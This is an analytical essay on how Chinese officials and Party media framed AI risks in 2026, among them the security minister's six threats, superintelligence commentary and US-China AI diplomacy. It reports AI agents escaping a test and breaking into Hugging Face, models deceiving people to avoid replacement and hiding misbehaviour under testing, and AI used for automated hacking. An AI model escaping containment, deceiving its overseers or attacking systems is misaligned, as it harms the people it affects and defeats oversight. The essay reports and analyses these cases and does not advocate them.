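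Chen discusses military change last, writing that whoever can use algorithms to see in finer detail, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI combined intelligence, assisted decisions, recognised targets, supported combat and shaped perceptions, moving from a "supporting role" to a "key role". The danger in this passage is that another army may use AI better than China's does.

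The six entries describe possible harms and the people responsible for them in some detail, but they give almost no indication of likelihood, which is the other part of threat perception. Their order is not a ranking by likelihood. Each heading begins with a matching Chinese adverb ("systemically", "disruptively", "structurally" and so on), a common device in Party prose, and the headings may partly reflect the need for a neat set.

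### The two American models

Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of the new phase in hacking. Chinese ministers rarely single out foreign AI products. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's name indicates its purpose.

Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The Chinese word he used for them, 标志, means a mark or sign. He was treating the models as evidence of what is now possible, a claim easier to defend than an accusation of attack. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that advanced models could reshape hacking within months. Martin adds that reports of software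 flaws had since reached record levels, though nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

The concern appears to extend beyond Chen's ministry. According to Antena 3, regulators, diplomats and academics told the Financial Times that Beijing had grown more worried about weaknesses in its cyber defences as Anthropic and OpenAI improved their models. Chinese officials had also raised AI safety with American officials and companies in the preceding weeks.

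Earlier in September, Calif, a small security company in California, showed how it could use AI tools to build an attack on WeChat, the app that more than a billion people use to send messages, pay for goods and run businesses. *AI armageddon looks different from China*, by the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, describes how the attack took full control of an account in seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Tencent, which owns WeChat, fixed the flaws after Calif reported them. A hostile group using the same attack could have sent faked political messages from accounts that people trusted, which would have combined Chen's first two threats.

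The models may also explain why "closed-source ecosystems" appear among the instruments of monopoly. If American companies decide who can use the best tools for finding flaws, Chinese defenders may be the last to learn about flaws in their own systems. Chinese developers argue that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are better for defence, and at least one good case supports them. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, a Reuters report, describes how the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But attackers can use open-weight models too, and Beijing would have reason to praise them even if they didn't help defenders, because they give Chinese companies an export advantage.

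Chen did not discuss China's own hacking. Days before his essay, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude for what the company called an autonomous programme of research into software flaws. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The case supports Chen's claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

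### Changes since April 2026

Five months earlier, Chen had surveyed threats to China in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal. Chen (2026) covered national security as a whole, with AI as one part of it. He called for struggles against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) sorts the threats into nearly the same six categories, but replaces blockades with the technology contest between great powers.

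The table compares his survey of external threats in April with the six threats of September.

| Threat | *Qiushi*, April 2026 | *China Cyberspace*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion | Foreign infiltration aimed at Party rule, with no mention of AI | First: faked media and automated accounts |
| Cyberattack | No separate entry | Second: automated hacking, with two American models named |
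| Espionage | More intense, with evolving techniques | Third: AI-assisted collection, and leaks through foreign AI products |
| Denial of technology | A struggle against blockades, and technological "close-quarters combat" | Fourth: export controls, standards and closed models |
| Social governance | No entry | Fifth: law and regulation falling behind |
| Military change | AI in the Iran war | Sixth: the same war, in nearly the same words |
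| Separatism and terrorism | Both prominent | Neither among the six |

Most of these differences follow from the change of subject. Taiwanese independence has little relevance to an essay on AI, and a survey of external challenges would naturally leave out the failings of Chinese regulation. But some dangers appear in both essays. In April, Chen described subversion and espionage as old dangers, without reference to AI. In September he kept both and described how AI could be used for each. He seems to have fitted AI into his existing list of enemies, which hardly changed.

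Cyberattack is the main exception. The April essay in *Qiushi* covered straits, rare earths and terrorism against Chinese interests overseas, but did not list hacking. The September essay listed it second. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, eight days before the *Qiushi* essay came out and probably too late to affect it. Growing awareness of the model's abilities is therefore a plausible cause of the change, especially as Chen named Mythos in September. But Chen was also writing for the internet regulator's magazine, whose readers would expect a good deal on cyberattacks, so the audience may explain some of the change.

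The military passage changed least. Both essays list the same five uses of AI in the Iran war, in the same order, which suggests that Chen or his drafters reused a stock paragraph. In April he added that the war had shown AI's enormous influence on future warfare "and even on human civilization". He was writing about weapons and great-power competition and did not suggest that machines might act on their own, so the phrase is weak evidence of existential concern. In the September passage that etnet quotes, he ends by saying that AI has risen to a "key role" in battle.

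### Runaway AI or hostile people

Within days, foreign readers disagreed about what Chen feared. The Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* describes his message as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control. An unnamed US official told the newspaper that the essay accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. Reuters also discussed the essay in a report on how China is preparing for AI to escape human control.

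Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought Chen was treating foreign AI models as an active threat to China. He told the New York Times that Beijing was approaching the coming talks through a "lens of rivalry" and would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. According to Thorbecke, Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI will help people tear society apart. She notes that Chen does not mention human extinction.

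The text supports Gao and Thorbecke's reading much better than the idea of an AI that escapes control. Under five of the six headings, people or governments do the harm: propagandists, hackers, spies and careless users, officials who impose export controls, and rival armies. The word "runaway" is the newspaper's. The US official's reported remark does not include it or specify which risks the Chinese government was privately discussing, so the remark is compatible with either reading. The Reuters report's passage on Chen concerns American models and Chinese infrastructure, and the report's evidence about escape comes from other Chinese documents.

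"Runaway" is fair in a weaker sense, if it means only that AI's abilities are growing faster than governments can respond. Chen's second and fifth threats both fit that sense. The fifth also comes closest to loss of control in the strict sense, since officials would find it hard to correct a system whose decisions they cannot explain, though his concerns there are prejudice, privacy and legal responsibility. Fully automated hacking might escape the control of the people who start it, but Chen presents it as a tool that some countries and organisations possess.

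Chen's remedies also suggest that losing control of advanced AI is not his main fear. According to UDN, the first is the Party's overall leadership, including Party control of the internet and of data. He then asks for better coordination among departments and a platform to monitor AI risks and issue regular guidance. Such a platform could be useful against a disobedient AI system as well as a foreign one. But Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chen also wants more research on computing chips, development frameworks and basic theory, and Antena 3 notes that he did not ask Chinese companies to slow down. Someone mainly afraid of losing control of AI would be unlikely to recommend building it faster without proposing some limit.

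However, Gao and Thorbecke both go somewhat beyond the text. Chen presents the two American models as signs of a trend, not as an active threat. Gao's prediction about the talks may prove right, but it rests on his own judgment of Beijing's priorities. Chen himself asked for deeper international cooperation and called AI an "international public good". Thorbecke gives social stability as the top concern, but Chen's first heading is the security of the political system, and society comes four headings later. A faked video that caused panic would matter to him mainly for its possible effect on Party rule. Neither reading accounts well for the fifth threat, that China's own laws are too slow.

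Other evidence shows that Beijing worries about losing control of AI, even if the essay might suggest otherwise. One day after the essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its safety framework that identifies loss of control as a core risk, as Martin reports. Xi had said in July that AI should always remain under human control. Kyle Chan, whose example of a faked Xi supports the Gao and Thorbecke reading, told the Los Angeles Times that China was growing more concerned about loss of control, but he cited Xi's speech and Chinese interest in the Hugging Face break-in, not Chen's list. Most likely, the regulator and the security ministry divide the work, with the regulator writing about systems that misbehave and the ministry about enemies who use them.

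Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also cautioned against reading the essay as a sign of common ground. He said the Party would certainly dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but it would be "a huge leap" to infer that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind. The Foreign Ministry dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" in the same week.

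### A ministry with an interest in threats

Chen's job gives him reasons to find foreign enemies. His ministry deals mainly with subversion and espionage, and hacking is closely related. If officials accept that AI makes all three worse, the ministry can expect more money, more staff and more say over technology companies. In April Chen called for "specialized organs", which include his ministry, to play their full part in national security, and for the entire population to receive security education. According to Trivium China, he also wanted to move from reacting to threats towards early warning and "proactive shaping", which would let security officials act before any harm occurred.

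The ministry also tends to blame foreign actors for domestic problems. In spring 2026 it published an article accusing foreign organisations of promoting "lying flat", the choice by some young Chinese to give up on competitive careers. The hostile public reaction became one of the most heavily censored topics of April, according to a digital-rights report by Human Rights in China, HRIC (2026). The ministry's claim that hostile forces are behind political rumours therefore needs independent support.

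Chen has an interest in making these claims, but some are more credible than others. His claim about hacking has the most support, because Western intelligence agencies reached much the same conclusion and the Calif researchers demonstrated the danger on a Chinese app. His complaint about export controls is based on public American rules. The fifth threat, slow legislation and opaque algorithms, is credible because Chen had little to gain for his ministry by including it, beyond pleasing the magazine that published him. Those problems fall mostly to lawmakers and the internet regulator.

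The first threat is the hardest to assess. Chen says that hostile forces are already using AI against the Party, but in the published extracts he does not identify any operation, date or foreign agency. He may have classified evidence, or he may be repeating what a minister of state security is expected to say. He names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber under the next heading, so he could be specific when he chose to be.

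## Party newspapers and journals on superintelligence

In 2026 the Party's press wrote inconsistently about the danger of an AI that turns against everyone, which was not among Chen Yixin's six threats. In January the *People's Daily* printed a scientist's warning that superintelligence could bring humanity to ruin. In July *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, said that AI is a tool and must stay one. In November it warned that AI might develop goals that threaten human survival.

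### Zeng Yi in the *People's Daily*

The January text, *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), is a conversation between Peng Fei, a staff commentator at the paper, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Peng begins by saying that people talk about AGI with enthusiasm but about superintelligence with misgivings, and that since October 2025 many scientists and public figures have signed a statement calling for a pause in work on superintelligence. Peng then asks how the two differ.

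Zeng calls AGI an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence, he says, would exceed people in every respect and is thought of as something close to a living being. It would develop its own consciousness, and people would struggle to understand its thoughts and actions, let alone control them. This goes further than the usual Western definition. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit with a petition against superintelligence, defines it only by performance, without requiring consciousness, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

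Zeng also cites researchers' findings that mainstream language models sometimes deceive people to avoid being replaced, and hide bad behaviour when they recognise a test. He asks what people should expect from superintelligence if 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) already behaves like this. He had just defined 通用人工智能 as AI near or at the human level, so either he believes that today's models qualify or he has slipped into the term's looser sense of "general-purpose AI".

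Peng then asks why this technological revolution should differ from earlier ones, which also caused alarm before societies learned to keep the benefits and limit the harm. Zeng replies that no earlier tool could think independently or surpass its makers. He considers the risk systemic, whereas the usual worries about jobs, privacy and education each concern one area of life. He sees the central dangers as failed alignment (the AI's goals do not match human values) and loss of control. A small mismatch could become catastrophic once a very capable system acts on it. He adds that such a system would inevitably learn from the record of human misconduct on the internet.

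Zeng's remedies are fairly technical. He argues that safety should be like a gene in the model that nobody can delete, and that developers should not weaken safeguards to gain performance. He thinks repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with short-term problems such as leaked data and false information. But he doubts that the main current method of alignment, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones, will work on superintelligence. He hopes that a superintelligent system could develop empathy and moral intuition by itself, which depends on his assumption that it would be conscious.

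Peng accuses some developed countries of pursuing superintelligence with the accelerator "pressed to the floor". Zeng writes more generally, opposing an arms race and calling for an international body with real power to act. He says that states, above all developed countries with advanced technology, have a duty to prevent blind development without rules. He concludes that a slightly slower pace is better than a rush that could lead humanity into irreversible danger. Xi's speeches and the State Council's plans contain no comparable advice to slow down.

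The dialogue has less authority than it might seem to. Peng interviews an outside expert under a personal byline on page 7, and the paper's website files the piece in its opinion section, under a column whose name means roughly "on the line with a commentator". Articles that speak for the Central Committee are signed only "commentator". The editors were willing to give Zeng's fears a national audience and to have a colleague set them out sympathetically, but that is far from the Central Committee endorsing a slower pace.

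A month later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed milder excerpts in English for foreign readers, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The editors kept Zeng's preference for going slowly and used it in the headline. They left out the findings about deceptive models, Zeng's statement that failed alignment and loss of control are the central risks, and Peng's remark about the accelerator. Zeng had singled out "developed countries" with advanced technology, but the English refers only to countries with advanced technology, which could include China. The editors may have made some of these cuts only to save space, but together the cuts removed most of the rivalry from the piece. Anyone who relied on the English would underestimate how far the Chinese original blames other countries.

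### *Qiushi* in July and the Marxist view of machines

*Qiushi* published *Let technology forever remain a tool of humans* (2026) on 15 July under the pen name Wen Ping. Discussions of Chinese views on superintelligence often include it alongside Zeng's dialogue, but it does not mention superintelligence, AGI or loss of control. Wen worries that people will willingly submit to technology. They may stop making independent judgments and accept whatever an algorithm produces, and their work may shrink to labelling data. The "deeper danger", according to Wen, is that AI could determine how society distributes information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. This would reduce people to "data nodes".

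Wen blames the habit of treating algorithms, data and computing power as the standard for every decision. Wen attributes this habit to unnamed people and traces it to Western "instrumental rationalism", which judges everything by its efficiency. Wen proposes laws on data and algorithms, ethics reviews from research through to use, legal responsibility for platforms and developers, and better public understanding of AI. Wen also draws on Chinese classics, including Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be limited to one function as a utensil is. Near the end, Wen quotes the "double-edged sword" remark that Xi had made a week earlier.

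Wen's argument rests on Marx. In this account, a machine is human ability turned into an object, and it extends what living people can do. Chinese Marxists call it "materialised labour" (物化劳动) because workers and engineers have already put their labour into it. Wen concludes that AI remains materialised labour and an extension of human intellect, no matter how refined the algorithm or how large the computing cluster.

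That sentence had appeared almost word for word a month earlier in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, in Yang Jianlei's *What Do We Need More as AI Grows Stronger?* (2026). Yang was one of three scholars the editors had invited to write about AI. Wen's version adds a phrase about model architecture. Either one writer copied the other or both used a common source. So although Wen is a *Qiushi* pen name, the sentence is better evidence of an established line at these journals than of a new idea at the top of the Party.

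Yang is more direct about what the line excludes. He writes that AI is not a mysterious "digital life", that the AI people really want is not another "mind" independent of humans, and that AI has no consciousness, value judgment or moral responsibility of its own. He warns that panic about machines replacing people, like blind faith in algorithms, could lead to "strategic misjudgment". The rest of his article is about China's opportunity. He points to its electricity supply, factories and data, notes that it still depends on others for high-end training chips, and hopes that foreign pressure will force Chinese engineers to find a more efficient path. Yang treats correcting the public's fear of AI as part of the effort to catch up.

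Marxism allows for domination by machines. Marx thought that factory machinery already dominated workers because of how capitalists owned and used it. Wang Shuixing draws a similar distinction between AI itself and its application in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*. Someone who reasons this way will look for the danger in owners and social systems, and may conclude that a socialist country can safely use technology that a capitalist country cannot.

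Wang Weiguang, a senior Marxist philosopher and member of China's top political advisory body, addressed the harder problem of an AI with its own goals in the journal *Marxist Philosophy* in 2026. In Cowhig's translation, Wang grants that AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace it in more and more activities. He denies that it can easily do so completely, because human thought grows out of social life, history and practical activity, which AI lacks. He concludes that since humanity can create AI, it will surely be able to control it.

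The conclusion does not follow, because people make many things that they later fail to control, such as pollution and financial crises, and these are dangerous without being conscious. An AI with no will of its own might still pursue a goal that its makers set badly. The Marxist account therefore conflicts with one of the two main versions of the threat, Zeng's picture of a conscious being close to life, but it is compatible with the other, an unconscious system that does great harm while carrying out its task.

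Not every scholar published in an official journal accepts the Marxist account of AI as a tool. In *Social Sciences in China*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) argues that AI is changing from a tool into an autonomous agent and describes superintelligence as a "novel Other". The article's publication suggests that authors do not all have to accept the Marxist account. That account has more weight in *Qiushi*, which exists to explain the Party's theory.

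### American warnings and the July break-in

Nine days after Wen's commentary, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Get Out of Control?*, which treated loss of control as a present danger. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a controlled cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Zhong opened by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened, and compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

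Zhong explained the incident with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI keeps converting land, energy and raw materials until paperclips cover a lifeless Earth. It removes whatever obstructs its task, without malice. Zhong concluded that an AI's actions could be unsafe even if its developer made every sentence it produced safe, because the system could combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route that its designers never imagined.

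Zhong takes loss of control seriously without giving up the Marxist account. In Zhong's view, people can lose control of a tool that has a badly chosen goal, enough ability and access to other tools. Zhong never suggests that the models wanted anything in the human sense. This position is more defensible than Zeng's prediction of consciousness or Wang Weiguang's assurance that makers can always control what they make.

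Zhong relied on foreigners for expert opinion. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had told a Shanghai conference in 2025 that the chance of AI escaping control completely was 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had issued similar warnings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears projected human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with the growing number of people who call the risk real. Zhong could also have quoted Zeng, a Chinese scientist who had told the World Peace Forum in Beijing three weeks earlier that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. Guancha (观察者网), a commercial news site in Shanghai, had used the remark as its headline.

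Zhong blamed Washington for the break-in, presenting it as an example of what happens when the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong also argued that the European Union regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation. Zhong rejected giving up AI and wanted governance to speed up while development continued. The article's proposals include monitoring, early warning, emergency response and clear limits on what AI agents may decide. It ends by opposing the overuse of "national security" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

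The charge is only partly convincing as an explanation of the incident. Zhong writes that the researchers had deliberately lowered the models' restrictions to measure their full hacking ability, and that the barrier around the test failed. Stricter American rules on such barriers might have prevented the escape. But any laboratory that tests dangerous abilities needs a barrier that holds, and Zhong does not say whether Chinese laboratories have better ones. Zhong is both reporting a real safety failure and criticising a competitor, and the two purposes are hard to separate.

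The website is also less authoritative than the printed journal. Zhong's article appeared under the site's name, and its lively tone and references to *The Terminator* and American internet users suggest that the editors wanted a wide audience.

Chinese outlets gave American extinction warnings prominent coverage in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". CBS News reported that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10 percent. Two days later Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report with the words "doomsday warning" in the headline. In the opening paragraph, translated by Cowhig, *Global Times* said that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity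 "within this decade". Read literally, that shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four. But *Global Times* also said in that paragraph that the researchers were not warning of an imminent high-level threat, so the report was not purely sensational.

On the same day, 观察者网 (Guancha)'s *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm") explained at length an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who had written that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI. The article compared researchers to gardeners who supply data and computing power and then watch complicated patterns grow inside the model. They can observe the result from outside, much as neuroscientists observe a brain, but cannot explain it line by line as they could an ordinary program. The article added that a newer difficulty arises as models work with outside tools, people and thousands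 of other AI agents, because their draft reasoning becomes harder to keep free from interference and so harder to rely on for supervision.

One of Guancha's subheadings describes AI, grown in giant computers, as "digital life", a phrase Yang Jianlei had rejected in June. If models grow in ways their developers can't explain, the fact that people made them gives little assurance that people can control them. Chinese readers could find a serious case against the view of AI as a tool on a popular domestic site, although it came as a warning from inside an American company.

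Such reports carried little risk for Beijing because they showed American companies' own employees describing them as reckless, and did not require anyone to discuss Chinese laboratories. But soon afterwards the Foreign Ministry dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering". This inconsistency suggests that there was no coordinated campaign to frighten the public about AI or to reassure it.

### The November article

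Around 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* moved much closer to Zeng's position. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The post's opening summary attributes the warning to the journal, not to a named author, and paraphrases it in English, keeping only one Chinese term, 智能爆发.

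That term is less precise than its English translation. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually refers to recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which could do the same in turn. Chinese writers often translate Good's phrase as 智能爆炸, using the word for a bomb going off. The *Qiushi* term uses 爆发, which can also describe an eruption, an outbreak or a sudden boom, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst". If they are right, the journal may have meant only very rapid progress. Its warning about goals and survival would be just as serious, but it would not show that *Qiushi* had accepted Good's account of how the danger arises.

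Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, said the article contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also mentions a more cautious reading, that the article expressed the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and adds that the article does not call for slowing down. The table lists it alongside the earlier texts.

| Text (2026) | Could AI act on goals that people do not want? | Advice on the pace of development |
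|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* dialogue, January | Yes, as a conscious superintelligence | Better to go slightly slower |
| *Red Flag Manuscript*, June | No, because it has no will or values | Seize the opportunity |
| *Qiushi*, 15 July | Not discussed | None |
| *Qiushi* website, 24 July | Yes, by pursuing its task without limits | Continue, with faster governance |
| *Qiushi*, November | Yes, in an "intelligence explosion" | No call to slow down |

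Sheehan's judgment holds up fairly well as far as language is concerned. Zeng's warning of irreversible danger in the *People's Daily* was about as strong, and that paper has at least as much standing as *Qiushi*, but Zeng was speaking for himself. Zhong's paperclip example is more vivid than anything in jacquesthibs's summary of the November article, but it appeared only on the website. Wen's article appeared in *Qiushi* itself but did not discuss an AI with goals of its own.

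The cautious reading concerns policy, so both readings can be correct. But calling the article "the journal's own view" makes it less important only in comparison with a decision by the leadership. *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee. If its editors wrote the article in the journal's name, it would outrank a signed contribution, just as an editorial in the *People's Daily* outranks Zeng's interview. If an outside scholar signed it, it would have much less authority, and Sheehan's comparison would be much weaker. The journal prints many kinds of article, and their outlooks differ. In May, Yu Xiaohui, the president of the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, presented AI in the journal as a strategic opportunity that China had to seize.

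The article's date needs no special explanation, because *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and its May and July articles on AI also appeared in the middle of the month. The editors could still have chosen the subject with Xi's 19 November meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in mind, since an article on human survival would have been useful preparation. Trump said after the meeting that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

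The evidence favours the cautious reading on policy. An article in *Qiushi* cannot assign tasks to ministries, and this one did not call on laboratories to stop short of the process it warned about. Some laboratories are openly pursuing that process. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The warning would matter more if it appeared in higher-level statements, as the "double-edged sword" phrase had by July. A statement by Xi about AI with its own goals, or a Central Committee document ordering officials to prevent an intelligence explosion, would be much better evidence that the leadership shared the fear.

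## Statements to foreign governments

Xi came closest to expressing the fear in *Qiushi*'s November article when speaking to foreigners. On 17 July 2026, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Her comment appears in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of short commentaries on the speech.

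A statement like this is hard to interpret because it has several audiences. American officials may take it as an offer to negotiate or as an attempt to restrict what they can do. Governments of poorer countries may take it as a promise that China will defend their interests. State media also publish such speeches for readers in China. Xi would have reasons to say something that suits all these audiences even if he did not believe it.

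### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

China was calling for human control of AI in its diplomacy well before 2026. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip export controls, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative called on developers to keep AI under human control and proposed testing based on levels of risk. It also opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

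Beijing repeated this combination of safety and access in July 2025. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good" and mentions its opportunities before its risks. According to *China calls for global AI cooperation*, a news report from that year's Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li listed a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on talent exchanges among the challenges, presenting these Chinese grievances as problems for everyone.

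Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi first spoke about it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that autumn, and said it could set rules for governing AI. *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, published by Dawn, contrasts this with Washington's refusal to have international bodies regulate AI. WAICO opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mainly in the Global South. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. According to Mint, Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both.

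Xi used the launch to make four general points and several specific offers. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), gives openness and innovation as the first point and making AI "secure and controllable" as the second. Under the second, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". He then said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In an Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) took this as a rebuke to American curbs on sharing technology.

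China's own white paper treats AI as a matter of national security, so Xi's objection must be to certain measures, most plausibly those that deny technology to China. He did not explain how to tell a legitimate measure from an overstretched one. By making the complaint in the same paragraph as the call for human control, he presented export controls as an obstacle to common safety.

It is also unclear what he meant by losing control, since Chinese policy uses "control" in several senses. Arcesati thinks it probably meant AI systems going wrong. She finds some support in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But she sees no clear sign that China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' concern about systems whose goals differ from those of their makers.

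Xi's offers were more specific. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, build AI centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and BRICS (a bloc of large emerging economies), and give 30 countries access to an AI system for weather warnings. He did not propose a limit on AI capabilities or say when a developer should stop development.

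### "Fearmongering" and "threat narratives"

On 14 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about calls for slower development of the most advanced AI, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all made over the preceding weekend. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). His reply seems at first to contradict Xi, and many foreign readers took it as dismissing the idea that AI is dangerous.

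The Chinese wording gives less support to that reading. The Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik quotes Guo as criticising people for 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* also uses "threat narratives" in its English version. The question to Guo combined the calls for a slowdown with a claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American national security. "Threat narratives" naturally describes that claim, because Chinese officials have complained for decades about talk of a "China threat". In the published reply, Guo does not say that AI is safe or that people will always be able to control it.

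Guo could have welcomed a slowdown, however, but he asked instead for "open and inclusive development". That week, Chinese officials were also dealing with disputes over access to technology. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry rejected American accusations that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power. ANI's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns* reports that China, meanwhile, proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries at the bloc's summit in New Delhi.

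Chinese spokespeople use frightening language about AI when discussing the American military. In March 2026, the Defence Ministry's Jiang Bin was asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI. Jiang warned that the dystopia of *The Terminator* could one day come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Jiang was objecting to American commanders letting AI influence decisions in war, rather than to machines turning on humanity as they do in the film.

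### Three summits in 2026

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University traces official US-China talks on AI to an earlier summit, in San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments then held one meeting on AI, in May 2024, and did not hold another for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

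After the Beijing summit, both governments said these talks would resume, but they described them differently. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Foreign Ministry reported "constructive exchanges" between the presidents and an agreement to hold a dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "AI protocols" and ranked them among the three most important achievements of the visit. The word "protocols" suggests agreed rules or procedures, whereas a dialogue commits the governments only to talking. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar difference in the official summaries of the whole summit, in which Washington promoted deals and Beijing promoted a doctrine.

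An American model, Anthropic's Mythos, had helped make the talks seem urgent. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing first treated Mythos as hype or a pretext for cutting off Chinese users. Officials then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The incentive comes from fear of how people might use a rival's AI, so it would exist even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

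Before the Washington talks, Xi said at the White House that both countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", and he put AI first among the subjects he wanted to discuss. Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* quotes both men. Two days later, Trump gave reporters nearly the opposite account of China's position, saying "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

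The written accounts of the Washington summit agree much more closely. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two commitments in nearly the same words. But it calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

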